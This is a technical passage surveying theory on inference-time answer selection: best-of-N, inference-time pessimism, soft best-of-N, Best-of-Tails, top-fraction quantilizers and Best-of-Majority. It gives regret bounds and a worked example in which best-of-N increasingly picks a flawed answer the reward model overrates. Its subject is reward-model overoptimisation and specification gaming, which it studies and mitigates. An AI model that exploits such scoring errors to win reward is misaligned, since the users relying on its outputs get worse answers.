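In the running example, best-of-N returns the right answer if the pool contains it and does not contain the flawed answer. The probability of this is the chance that the pool lacks the flawed answer, minus the chance that it lacks both:

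accuracy = 0.9999^N − 0.9799^N

The table compares the resulting regret with the uniform-coverage bound. With the constants from the proof, that bound is e^(−N/C∞) + 2√(C · ε²) + ε/2 + √(N · ε²).

| N | Accuracy | Regret | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 170 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 263 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.63 | 1.99 |

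Accuracy peaks at N = 263. Beyond that, nearly every pool already contains the right answer, so extra samples mostly raise the chance of drawing the flawed one.

The bound is about 18 times the true regret at the peak. The more general bound, which uses C instead of C∞, is even looser. With its explicit constants, it applies only from N = 950 and never falls below 1.25, although regret in this example cannot exceed 1. The uniform-coverage bound is more useful for choosing N. It is lowest at N = 170, where accuracy is within two percentage points of the peak.

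Much of the looseness comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which allows for the most harmful errors at each N, those on answers with probability roughly 1/N. The flawed answer has probability 1 in 10,000, so at N = 263 only 2.6% of pools contain it. The step is much tighter at N = 10,000. The flawed answer contributes 0.0001 to the squared error, so its part of the bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, and best-of-N returns it 63% of the time.

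The best N also varies by prompt. If the flawed answer were ten times as common, accuracy would peak at 82% with N = 151 and fall to 76% at N = 263. A developer cannot see these probabilities, and a single N will be too small for some prompts and too large for others.

### Inference-time pessimism

Best-of-N uses N both to find good answers, which calls for a large N, and to limit the damage from bad scores, which calls for a small one. Huang and colleagues separate these purposes in a procedure they call inference-time pessimism. The name comes from the principle, in reinforcement learning on fixed data, of distrusting high estimates where there is little evidence for them.

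The procedure aims for the answer distribution π that solves

maximise (average of r̂(y) over answers from π) − (β/2) · (C_π − 1)

Here C_π is the coverage coefficient with π as the comparator, and (C_π − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the base model in Huang and colleagues' convention. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average scoring error on π's answers is at most √(C_π · ε²). Unlike a KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty therefore acts directly on C_π, which limits the harm from bad scores.

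The optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by the weight

w(y) = relu((r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold λ is the number that makes the weights average 1 over the base model's answers. Answers that score below λ get no weight, and above λ the weight increases in proportion to the score. The tilted policy's weights increase exponentially instead.

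The exact λ depends on the scores of all possible answers, so the procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of relu((r̂(y) − λ)/β) over these answers is 1. The average falls steadily as λ rises, so sorting the scores and passing through them once is enough.
3. Draw up to N new answers. Accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (1 − λ)/β is the largest weight any answer could have, and return the first accepted answer.
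4. If the procedure accepts none of them, return one more draw from the base model.

In the running example, take β = 0.008. If λ lies between 0 and 0.9, only the right answer and the flawed answer have positive weights, and λ must satisfy

0.02 · (0.9 − λ) + 0.0001 · (1 − λ) = 0.008

This gives λ ≈ 0.502. The right answer's weight is (0.9 − 0.502)/0.008, or about 49.7, which raises its probability from 2% to 99.4%. The flawed answer's weight is about 62.2, which raises its probability from 0.01% to 0.6%. The flawed answer has the larger weight because its score is higher, but the weights are similar enough that the right answer keeps most of its 200-to-1 advantage under the base model. Best-of-N picks the flawed answer over the right one whenever both are in the pool, regardless of that advantage.

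The regret of 0.006 is about a fifth of best-of-N's regret at its best N. The rejection step accepts one answer in 62 on average, so with N = 500 it accepts none in only about one run in 3,000. Errors in λ have little effect here. If the first batch of 500 answers included only five right ones instead of the expected ten, and no flawed one, λ would come out at 0.1, and the flawed answer would still appear only 0.6% of the time.

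### What pessimism guarantees

The regret bound for the ideal distribution π takes three steps:

- On the comparator's answers, the true reward exceeds the score by at most √(C · ε²) on average.
- Since π maximises the penalised objective, the comparator's average score exceeds π's by at most (β/2) · (C − C_π).
- On π's own answers, the score exceeds the true reward by at most √(C_π · ε²) on average. This is at most β · C_π/2 + ε²/(2β), because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

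When we add these up, C_π cancels:

regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + β · C/2 + ε²/(2β)

The term β · C/2 is the regret due to caution, since a large β discourages even justified departures from the base model. The term ε²/(2β) is the remaining risk of overoptimisation. Their sum is smallest at β = √(ε²/C), where the whole bound is 2√(C · ε²). This has the same form as the lower bound for all procedures but is eight times as large. Huang and colleagues prove that the practical version, with an estimated λ and a finite number of draws, has the same guarantee up to constant factors.

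This bound is also loose in the running example. At β = 0.008 it is 0.34, while the true regret is 0.006. The true regret is below even the lower bound of 0.03, which is possible because the lower bound applies to the worst problem with the same coverage and squared error.

The required number of samples N is of order 1/β, up to logarithms, because no answer's weight exceeds 1/β + 1. At β = 0.05, this weight limit is 21, while exact sampling from the tilted policy can need 485 million draws. At the best β for pessimism, N must be of order √C/ε. In the running example, this is about 410, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the N that balances the best-of-N bound is about 200.

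Some of this extra regret is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues show that any procedure that draws fewer than about 1/ε samples has regret at least of order 1/N, up to logarithms, on some problem. Their result covers problems with low coverage coefficients, so it leaves open whether the additional factor of √C is necessary.

The guarantee is scaling-monotonic, meaning that for a fixed β it holds for every sufficiently large N. Adding samples brings the output distribution closer to the same target, whereas in best-of-N it changes the target. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if a smaller pool happens to have regret below the bound, but regret stays within the bound.

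Setting β optimally requires both the squared reward error and the comparator's coverage for the prompt, and a developer normally knows neither. To estimate the error, someone has to judge the true quality of a sample of answers. Coverage is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the base model gives the answers the developer is looking for. Even with both numbers, a developer could not get the same worst-case guarantee from best-of-N.

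A rough choice of β may be good enough. In the running example, with enough samples, any β from about 0.0002 to 0.019 gives at least 95% accuracy. The highest value in this range is more than 80 times the lowest. Best-of-N reaches 95% only for N between 168 and 512, roughly a threefold range. However, too large a β makes the weights too even, and at 0.1 accuracy falls to 20%.

Pessimism can also be needlessly cautious. Suppose a reward model scored every answer exactly 0.1 too low. Its squared error would be 0.01, 33 times that of the running example, and the recommended β would be nearly six times as large. Yet it would rank the answers perfectly, so plain best-of-N with a large N would do better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too conservative when the reward model already underrates answers.

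### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(r̂(y_i)/β), so it too allows the strength of selection to be set independently of the number of samples, here through β. In the running example with β = 0.1 and unlimited samples, it returns the right answer 98% of the time, though the available guarantees are much weaker.

Aminian and colleagues bound its regret against the best possible answers. They assume that rewards and scores are bounded and that some answers receive the maximum score. They replace the squared reward error with a quantity that depends on β:

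E_β = β · ln(average of e^((r̂(y) − r(y))²/β) over answers from p)

For very large β, this is the ordinary squared error ε². As β shrinks it puts more weight on the largest errors, and as β approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error on any answer the base model can give. Let C_true be 1 divided by the base model's total probability of the truly best answers, and C_score the same for the highest-scoring answers. The bound is

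regret ≤ √E_β · (√C_true + √C_score) + √(2 ln(1 + (C_score − 1)/N)) + β · ln C_true

The term that depends on N comes from approximating the tilted policy with a finite pool of candidates, and it goes to zero as N grows. The last term is the regret from not always choosing the highest-scoring candidate.

Setting β to zero gives a bound for best-of-N that also improves with N. The bound of Huang and colleagues grows with N, but the two results are consistent because this one assumes a limit on the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. If the reward model is never far wrong about any answer, sampling a large pool does little harm. Learned reward models rarely come with a guarantee that their largest error is small.

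Softening gives a better bound than best-of-N when the reduction in √E_β, multiplied by (√C_true + √C_score), exceeds β · ln C_true. (The condition printed by Aminian and colleagues omits the square roots on the errors.) This condition is most likely to hold when a few answers have very large errors and the rest have small ones. Because it compares two upper bounds, meeting it does not prove that softening has lower regret.

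The running example has this kind of error, but the bound does not help there. The flawed answer is the only one with the top score, so C_score is 10,000. Since E_β is never below ε², the first part of the bound is at least 0.0173 × (7.1 + 100), or 1.85, for every β.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) prove a stronger result in *Privacy Without Regret*. They add Gumbel noise to each score and return the candidate with the highest total, which is mathematically the same as soft best-of-N. They originally added the noise to make it harder to infer from the answers the data of any one person whose comparisons trained the reward model. They prove that with β = √(ε²/C) and enough samples, the regret is at most of order √(C · ε²), which is optimal.

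The proof assumes that the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution over the base model's answers. This excludes the rare, large errors that make overoptimisation dangerous. In the running example, the root-mean-square error is 0.017, so an error of 1 would be 58 standard deviations out under a normal distribution. At the recommended β of 0.0024, the tilted policy returns the flawed answer almost every time, because that answer's 0.1 lead in score multiplies its relative weight by e^41. Inference-time pessimism with the same β returns the right answer 99% of the time.

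Jain and colleagues suggest that their qualitative conclusions hold without the normality assumption, but the example shows that the optimal guarantee at this β does not. The number of samples is another obstacle, since it grows like e^(1/β), which is more than 10^177 here. To avoid this exponential growth, they also develop a private version of inference-time pessimism. Its regret is of order √(C · (ε² + σ)), where σ is the scale of the added noise.

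### Best-of-Tails

A fixed degree of caution may suit some prompts and not others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to set it for each prompt from the pattern of the highest scores. Their method uses a family of penalties called Tsallis divergences, with a parameter α that runs from 1, the KL divergence, to 2, a form of the chi-squared divergence. It gives each candidate the weight

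(1 + (α − 1) · r̂(y)/β)^(1/(α−1))

and picks one of the N candidates with probability proportional to its weight. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r̂(y)/β), as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is 1 + r̂(y)/β, which increases only linearly with the score.

The method chooses α from the gaps between the top scores and the maximum score of 1. The theory assumes that the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail. A small κ means that such scores are rare. The method estimates κ from the top K candidates with a standard statistical tool, the Hill estimator. This averages the logarithm of how many times larger the gap of candidate K + 1 is than the gap of each candidate above it. The method then sets

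α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a reference value, such as the median κ across prompts. A prompt with κ = κ₀ gets α = 1.5.

The argument for this rule starts from a regret bound that holds for any reweighting of the base model:

regret ≤ finite-sample error − gain in average score + √(C − 1) · (ε + root-mean-square score) + √(C_π · ε²)

C_π is again the coverage coefficient of the reweighted distribution. Only the finite-sample error, the gain and the last term depend on how the method selects. For inference-time pessimism in the running example with β = 0.008, the bound is 0.25 plus the finite-sample error. Hsu and colleagues then approximate the parts that depend on selection for very large and very small κ. With a heavy tail, the error term matters most, which favours α near 2. There is more to gain from rare high scores when the tail is light, which favours α near 1.

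This is weaker support than Huang and colleagues provide for pessimism. The comparison is between approximate upper bounds in two extreme cases, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula connecting them is a heuristic. They also warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can mislead when the scores form separate clusters, as in the running example. Because κ describes only the scores, the method would choose the same α for two reward models with the same score distribution, even if one scores excellent answers correctly and the other overrates bad ones.

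The weights in *Best-of-Tails* also differ from those of inference-time pessimism at α = 2. The exact optimum for a chi-squared penalty subtracts a prompt-dependent threshold λ and can exclude low-scoring answers. *Best-of-Tails* uses the constant 1 in place of λ, so every candidate with a score of zero or more keeps some weight. The selection therefore depends on where zero falls on the score scale. Adding 0.5 to every score would make the weights more equal, even though the differences between scores would not change. With inference-time pessimism, λ would rise by 0.5 and the selection would stay the same.

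## Bounds on win rate instead of expected reward

Best-of-N can achieve much lower expected reward than inference-time pessimism, even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by using a different measure. Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers, and best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. They therefore argue that a theory of best-of-N should use pairwise comparisons to measure both the reward model's error and the procedure's success.

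*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever scores it assigns. In policy optimisation, such a model can do worse than one that makes ranking mistakes.

Comparisons also show which of two answers has the higher reward more readily than they show the size of the gap. If people almost always prefer one answer, their choices barely show whether the gap is large or very large. Sriraman and Block note that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the data needed to estimate rewards grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

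### Pairwise error and the E_M divergence

Win rate is again measured against a fresh answer from the base model, but the winner is now the answer with the higher true reward. Win-rate regret is the comparator's win rate minus the procedure's.

To define the pairwise error, draw two answers from the base model. The true result of the comparison is 1 if the first answer has the higher true reward, 0 if it has the lower, and ½ for a tie. The predicted result follows the same rule but uses the reward model's scores. Then

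ε_pw = average of |predicted result − true result| over pairs of answers from p

A reversed order counts as an error of 1. A tie in only one of the two rankings counts as ½.

In the running example, the reward model makes two kinds of mistake:

- It ranks the flawed answer above the right one. Such a pair comes up with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.0001, which adds 0.000004 to the error.
- It ranks the flawed answer above the other wrong answers, although all of them are worth 0. Such a pair comes up with probability 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9799, and half of this is 0.000098.

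The pairwise error is therefore about 0.0001.

Sriraman and Block also replace the coverage coefficient, with a quantity called the E_M divergence:

E_M = sum of max(q(y) − M · p(y), 0) over all answers

E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. If a procedure can make no answer more than M times as likely as it is under the base model, its probabilities must fall short of the comparator's by at least E_M in total. In the running example, the comparator always gives one answer, which has probability 0.02 under the base model, so E_M is 1 − M/50 for M up to 50 and zero for larger M.

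E_M is less sensitive to rare answers than the other measures of coverage. For the earlier comparator with a coverage coefficient of about 13 and uniform coverage of 1,000, E_M falls to 1% by M = 3.

### The bound for best-of-N

For any M of at least 1, Sriraman and Block's proof gives

win-rate regret ≤ E_M + ½ · e^(−N/M) + (M + N) · ε_pw

The proof introduces a capped comparator, which is the closest distribution to the comparator that makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base model does. It then has three parts:

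1. Replace the comparator with the capped one, and the true ranking with the reward model's. Capping moves a share E_M of the probability, so it changes the win rate by at most E_M. The change of ranking costs at most M · ε_pw, because ranking mistakes are at most M times as frequent under the capped comparator as under the base model.
2. Compare the capped comparator with best-of-N under the reward model's ranking. As in the proof for expected reward, best-of-N does at least as well as rejection sampling from the same candidates, which here fails to imitate the capped comparator with probability at most e^(−N/M).
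3. Return to the true ranking for the answers from best-of-N. This costs at most N · ε_pw, because best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely.

In the running example, M = 50 removes the E_M term. The rest of the bound reaches its minimum of 0.034 at N = 229. The actual accuracy there is 96.8%, a tenth of a percentage point below the peak at N = 263. The actual win-rate regret is 0.016, so the bound is about twice the true value, whereas the earlier bound based on squared error was 18 times too high at the peak.

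The bound still grows with N, and the regret can too. In the running example, win-rate regret reaches 0.32 at N = 10,000. With unlimited samples, the win rate of best-of-N falls to 49%, just below the 50% of a single draw, because best-of-N then returns the flawed answer, which ties with most others.

### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal by this measure

Sriraman and Block prove a matching limit for every procedure that samples from the base model and scores the results. For any such procedure and any ε below ½, there is a problem with pairwise error of at most ε on which

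win-rate regret ≥ (1/6) · minimum over M of (M · ε + E_M)

In the hard problem, the reward model gives every answer the same score, but a small set of answers is truly better than the rest. The base model gives an answer from this set with probability ε. The scores are the same whichever set is better, so the set can be chosen so that the procedure returns an answer from it with probability at most 2ε. The comparator does so with probability K · ε, for some K ≥ 4 with K · ε ≤ 1. The win-rate regret is half the difference between these two probabilities, which is at least (K − 2) · ε/2.

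The proof assumes that no single answer has positive probability under the base model. This is an idealisation, though a reasonable one for long texts.

Setting N = M · ln(1/ε_pw) in the upper bound gives best-of-N a regret of order M · ε_pw · ln(1/ε_pw) + E_M, which matches the lower bound except for the logarithm. Sriraman and Block sometimes describe best-of-N as optimal up to constant factors, but their theorems prove this only up to the logarithmic factor.

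E_M is at most C/M, where C is the coverage coefficient, so the best choice of M gives regret of order √(C · ε_pw), up to the logarithm. For expected reward, the best guarantee for best-of-N was only of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), and no procedure could guarantee better than order √(C · ε²).

The results differ because the two error measures permit different kinds of mistake. With a given squared error, a reward model can be very wrong about rare answers or moderately wrong about more common ones, and a single N cannot protect well against both. In a pairwise comparison, no mistake is larger than 1, so a limit on pairwise error restricts how common mistakes can be. The natural protection is to cap how much selection can multiply any answer's probability, and best-of-N caps this at N.

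Best-of-N also uses close to the minimum number of samples. Even with perfect scores, some problems require

N ≥ ln(1/(2δ)) / ln(M/(M−1))

to bring win-rate regret down to δ against a comparator with E_M = 0. The good answers in these problems have a total probability of 1/M, and a procedure cannot return one that it has not drawn. For M = 50 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 194 samples. The bound for best-of-N guarantees the same regret with 196 when the scores are perfect.

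### Choosing at random from the top of the pool

Like inference-time pessimism, Sriraman and Block's remedy separates the size of the search from the strength of selection. It uses a penalty on E_M, and its target is the distribution π that solves

maximise (average of r̂(y) over answers from π) − R · E_M(π)

where R is the highest possible score and E_M(π) treats π as the comparator. Exceeding the cap costs at least as much as the best possible gain in score, so the optimum can stay within it. The best use of the cap is to give the highest-scoring answers M times their base probability until the total reaches 1. The result is the base model restricted to the top 1/M of its answers by score.

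The practical version is short:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Keep the N/M highest-scoring answers, rounding the number up and breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of these at random.

When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. For larger N, no answer is more than M times as likely as it is under the base model, so extra samples do not strengthen the selection. Up to constants, the regret bound is E_M + M · ε_pw plus a term for the finite pool.

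In the running example with M = 50, the top 2% of answers is made up of the flawed answer, which has probability 0.01%, and right answers, which have probability 1.99%. Accuracy therefore approaches 99.5% as N grows, but getting close to that limit can take a very large pool.

| N | Best-of-N | Random choice from the top 1/50 | Random choice from the top 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96% | 80% | 94% |
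| 1,000 | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 97% | 99% |
| No limit | 0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

With N = 200 and M = 50, the rule keeps four answers. The pool contains four right answers on average but often has fewer, in which case wrong answers fill the remaining places. A stricter cut leaves a margin for this variation. With M = 100, the rule loses half a percentage point in the limit but does much better at practical values of N.

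Sriraman and Block state that the loss from using a finite pool is of order 1/N. This is correct when all scores differ, but their proof mishandles ties. They break ties with random numbers, then treat the selected answer's number as typical, although selection favours high numbers. In the running example, where most scores tie, the loss at M = 50 shrinks only as √(M/N).

They also prove that, even with the best β, the win-rate regret of inference-time pessimism can exceed that of the top-fraction rule by any chosen factor. Suppose the reward model in the running example scored the right answer 0.1 instead of 0.9. The ranking would be unchanged, so best-of-N and the top-fraction rule would perform as before. Pessimism uses the size of the scores, so it would favour the flawed answer more strongly. Its accuracy would be at most 95%, compared with 99.5% for the top-fraction rule. This is consistent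 with the guarantee for pessimism, because the reward model's squared error would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0163.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already proposed the top-fraction rule in 2015 for AI agents in general, and called such an agent a quantilizer. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction, by expected utility, of a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. She wanted to avoid the extreme actions that an agent may find when it maximises an incomplete description of what people want.

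Sriraman and Block's rule is a quantilizer with the base model as its base distribution and the reward model's score as its utility, though they do not cite Taylor. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* describes the finite version, which chooses at random from the top percentile of N sampled actions.

Taylor's main guarantee bounds the expected cost that the utility function leaves out. Choosing from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. She also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

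The guarantee follows from the same cap on probabilities. If no action becomes more than M times as likely, the average of any non-negative cost grows by at most a factor of M. The term M · ε_pw in Sriraman and Block's bound is Taylor's guarantee with ranking mistakes as the cost. The running example reaches the limit, since choosing from the top 1/50 raises the flawed answer's probability by a factor of 50, from 0.01% to 0.5%. Sriraman and Block add an analysis of finite pools, regret bounds against a comparator and the matching lower bound.

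*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when such a guarantee is useful. It splits the true value of an action into the explicit reward and a hidden part. If the explicit reward can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a bounded amount, a quantilizer gives the best worst-case guarantee. If only the overrating is bounded, either full maximisation or imitation of the base distribution has a better guarantee. If neither is bounded, only imitation has a guarantee.

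Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, the quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward, but they clearly beat imitation in only one. These quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about selecting from a pool of text.

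*When to use quantilization* explains that a smaller fraction raises the expected score but allows the hidden loss to grow in inverse proportion to the fraction. If the scores barely differ, sampling from the base distribution is better. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason for concern is that the caps multiply across steps. A system that selects from the top 1/50 at each of five successive steps can make a particular sequence up to 50⁵, or about 300 million, times as likely.

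### What win rate leaves out

Win rate ignores how much worse a losing answer is. Suppose nearly all of the base model's answers to a medical question have rewards between 0.9 and 1. An answer with a reward of 0.89 and a dangerous one with a reward of 0 would both lose to nearly all of them, so the two would have almost the same win rate against the base model.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) turns this into a general objection to learning from comparisons. It proves that no algorithm that sees only which of two answers people prefer can always find the best available model. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the spelling or style on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although the medical correction may matter far more. The Bradley–Terry model cannot recover this difference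 in importance, because people would choose the better answer almost every time in either case.

Both sides of the dispute accept that comparisons give little information about how much better one answer is than another. Sriraman and Block conclude that the theory should use only the order of the answers, whereas Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should collect other data. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and gathered more than 25,000 such judgements. Each took labellers roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these judgements predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. This suggests that the amounts carry real information, although the labellers did not have to pay them.

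Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not ensure a small regret in expected reward. They prove that this regret can be arbitrarily large, using rewards without an upper limit. Yet the problem also arises with rewards between 0 and 1, as in this example:

| Answer | Probability under the base model | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 |
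| Poor answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| All other answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

The only ranking mistake is between the top two answers, so the pairwise error is 0.0002. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns the poor answer. The win rate of best-of-1,000 is 98.5%, one percentage point below that of the excellent answer, but its regret in expected reward is 0.98. For any N, best-of-N returns the excellent answer at most about 25% of the time.

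The opposite can happen when many answers are almost equally good, because tiny errors in the scores can then change their order. Sriraman and Block show that if half of the base model's answers are nearly tied, the pairwise error can be at least 1/16 even when the squared error is arbitrarily small. These mistakes barely affect expected reward, but they count in full under Sriraman and Block's version of win rate, in which the better answer always wins, however small its lead. Real judges would often split about evenly on such pairs.

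*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a more formal argument for win rate. Zhang and Ranganath require a measure of a model's quality to increase with the probability that people prefer its answer, and to weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that the only measures that meet these conditions are win rate and variants that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability.

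The theorem supports win rate less strongly than it may seem to, because one of the variants it permits uses the log-odds, and under the Bradley–Terry model that variant equals expected reward up to a constant. The theorem therefore does not rule out expected reward if the model is correct. That is a demanding assumption, since the model requires that people who prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

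When every answer is either right or wrong, win-rate regret is exactly half the regret in expected reward, so the choice of measure doesn't affect which procedure is better.

Win rate suits chat, summaries and other writing when people judge a product by comparing answers side by side and a bad answer is only less pleasing. Public leaderboards often compare answers with those of a strong fixed model instead of the base model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the fixed model's probability for an answer to the base model's. L can be enormous for long answers, and they reject a similar assumption about the comparator as unrealistic for long texts.

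Expected reward is the better measure when the size of a loss matters and someone can estimate it, as with financial losses, medical harm or irreversible actions by an agent. It requires scores that reflect the size of the loss, which comparisons alone may not provide. If nobody can estimate the harm but the base model rarely causes it, a cap on how much selection can raise an answer's probability still offers some protection. Under the top-fraction rule with M = 50, a harmful answer that the base model gives once in 100,000 attempts will appear at most once in 2,000, however the reward model scores it.

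## Bounds when k answers may be submitted

The bounds so far apply to procedures that return one answer, but some users can submit several. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each part of it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, from which a selection procedure chose up to 50 per problem to submit.

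Submitting k answers instead of one makes the reward model's task easier, because the right answer only has to be among the top k. Di and colleagues work out how much this helps and propose a rule for selecting the k answers.

### Regret with k submissions

The regret of a procedure that submits up to k different answers is

regret = (average of r(y) over answers from the comparator) − (average of the highest r(y) among the submitted answers)

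Di and colleagues assume that exactly one answer has the top reward of 1 and that the comparator always gives that answer, so C is 1 divided by that answer's probability under the base model. Other answers may receive partial credit. If they all receive 0, regret is the probability that none of the submitted answers is right.

The analysis uses two measures of the reward model's accuracy. One is the squared reward error ε². The other is the error at the right answer,

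ε_right = |r̂(right answer) − 1|

In the running example, ε_right is 0.1. It can never exceed √(C · ε²), which is 0.12 here, because ε² includes the right answer's error. The two errors need separate treatment because submitting more answers reduces the harm from only one of them.

### Why majority voting can fail

Majority voting submits the k answers that occur most often in the pool. In the running example with k = 1 and a large pool, it submits the most common wrong answer, which has probability 0.3, while the right answer has probability 0.02. A perfect reward model would not help, because plain voting does not use the scores.

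With more submissions, the result depends on how the remaining 68% of the probability is split among the other wrong answers. If each has a probability below 2%, the right answer comes second and k = 2 is enough. If three have 10% each and the rest are below 2%, the right answer comes fifth, so k must be at least 5. Voting fails whenever at least k wrong answers are each more common than the right one, and drawing more samples makes this failure more certain.

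Weighted voting multiplies each answer's frequency by an increasing function w of its score. If w is the score itself, the right answer in the running example gets 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the most common wrong answer gets 0.3 × 0 = 0. Weighted voting succeeds here, but it would fail if the reward model gave that wrong answer a score above 0.06.

Di and colleagues prove that weighted voting can fail even when every score is correct. Their example has k answers worth half credit, each 2w(1)/w(½) times as common as the right answer, where w(s) is the weight given to a score of s. This ratio is 4 if the weight equals the score. The ratio is set so that each half-credit answer gets about twice the right answer's weighted vote, and together they fill all k submissions. With at least 9C · ln(2k + 2) samples, the regret is at least ¼.

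This failure depends on partial credit. If wrong answers are worth 0, the scores are correct, and w(0) = 0, then weighted voting submits the right answer whenever the pool contains it.

### Why best-of-N fails in large pools

With k submissions, best-of-N submits the k different answers with the highest scores. In the running example, a second submission removes overoptimisation, because the right answer ranks second even if the flawed answer ranks first. Best-of-N therefore succeeds whenever the pool contains the right answer.

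To make best-of-N fail with two submissions, a problem needs two different flawed answers that both outscore the right one. With k submissions it needs k of them. For all of them to appear regularly in a pool of N samples, each needs a probability of roughly 1/N. If the reward model overrates each by δ, they contribute k · δ²/N to the squared reward error. Setting this equal to ε² gives

δ = √(N · ε²/k)

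The same total error must be spread over k answers, so each can be overrated by less. This gives the factor 1/√k, so submitting four times as many answers halves the regret that a given squared error can cause.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form. For C ≥ 2k and N ≥ C, there is a problem on which best-of-N has regret of at least a constant times

min(1, √(N · ε²/k))

The construction uses 2k flawed answers instead of k. With only k, best-of-N would fail only if the pool contained all of them, which would weaken the bound by a logarithmic factor. When N is below C, a simpler problem gives a regret of at least ¼, because the pool often lacks the right answer.

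Extra submissions therefore only postpone overoptimisation in the worst case. Once N reaches about k/ε², the lower bound is a constant again.

Some scorers never cause this failure. For one submission, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) derives an exact formula for the accuracy of best-of-N from the share of right answers at each score. If this share never falls as the score rises, more samples never reduce accuracy. As the pool grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers at the highest score. In the running example this share is zero, because only the flawed answer has the highest score.

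### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues' rule, Best-of-Majority, uses frequency to decide which scores to trust. They argue that a reward model is likelier to be wrong about answers the base model rarely gives, because its training data contains few of them. The rule has four steps:

1. Draw N answers and count how often each different answer occurs.
2. Drop every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α.
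3. Score the remaining answers.
4. Submit the k with the highest scores, or all of them if no more than k remain.

An answer only has to be common enough to pass the threshold, even though the name suggests it needs a majority. The rule then selects by score from the answers that pass. With α = 0, it is the same as best-of-N.

The threshold in the theory is 3/(4C), three quarters of the right answer's probability, which is 0.015 in the running example. The right answer's probability of 0.02 is above the threshold, and the flawed answer's 0.0001 is far below. Common wrong answers also pass the threshold, but their score is 0. The table shows how often each rule succeeds, with a lower threshold for comparison.

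| N | Best-of-N, k = 1 | Best-of-N, k = 2 | Best-of-Majority, k = 1, threshold 0.015 | Best-of-Majority, k = 1, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96% | 98% | 76% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At N = 200, an answer must appear at least three times to meet the threshold of 0.015. The right answer appears four times on average, but fewer than three times in 24% of pools. A threshold this close to the right answer's probability is reliable only with a larger pool.

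The lower threshold leaves a wider margin for random variation in the counts. At N = 1,000 it requires five copies, while the pool contains on average 20 copies of the right answer and usually none of the flawed one. At N = 200 it requires only one copy, which every sampled answer has, so the filter removes nothing. Once the filter has removed the flawed answer, a second submission barely helps Best-of-Majority in this example.

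### How the proof works

The proof first shows that a large enough pool is very likely to give a filter that keeps the right answer and removes every answer whose probability is below 1/(4C).

The right answer's expected share of the pool is 1/C. The probability that this share drops below 3/(4C) is at most e^(−N/(32C)) by the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability that a count falls far from its average.

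Rare answers are harder to handle because there may be millions of them, and the sum of their small individual risks could be too large to be useful. Di and colleagues put the rare answers into at most 4C groups, each with a total probability of at most 1/(2C). If a rare answer passes the threshold, its group's combined share must also exceed it. This happens with probability at most e^(−N/(20C)) for each group, so the total risk is at most 4C·e^(−N/(20C)).

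Suppose now that the filter is good. If the rule submits the right answer, regret is zero. Otherwise it submits k different answers that all score at least as high as the right one:

- Each submitted answer has a probability of at least 1/(4C), so the squared reward error includes its squared error with at least that weight. The k squared errors therefore add up to at most 4C · ε².
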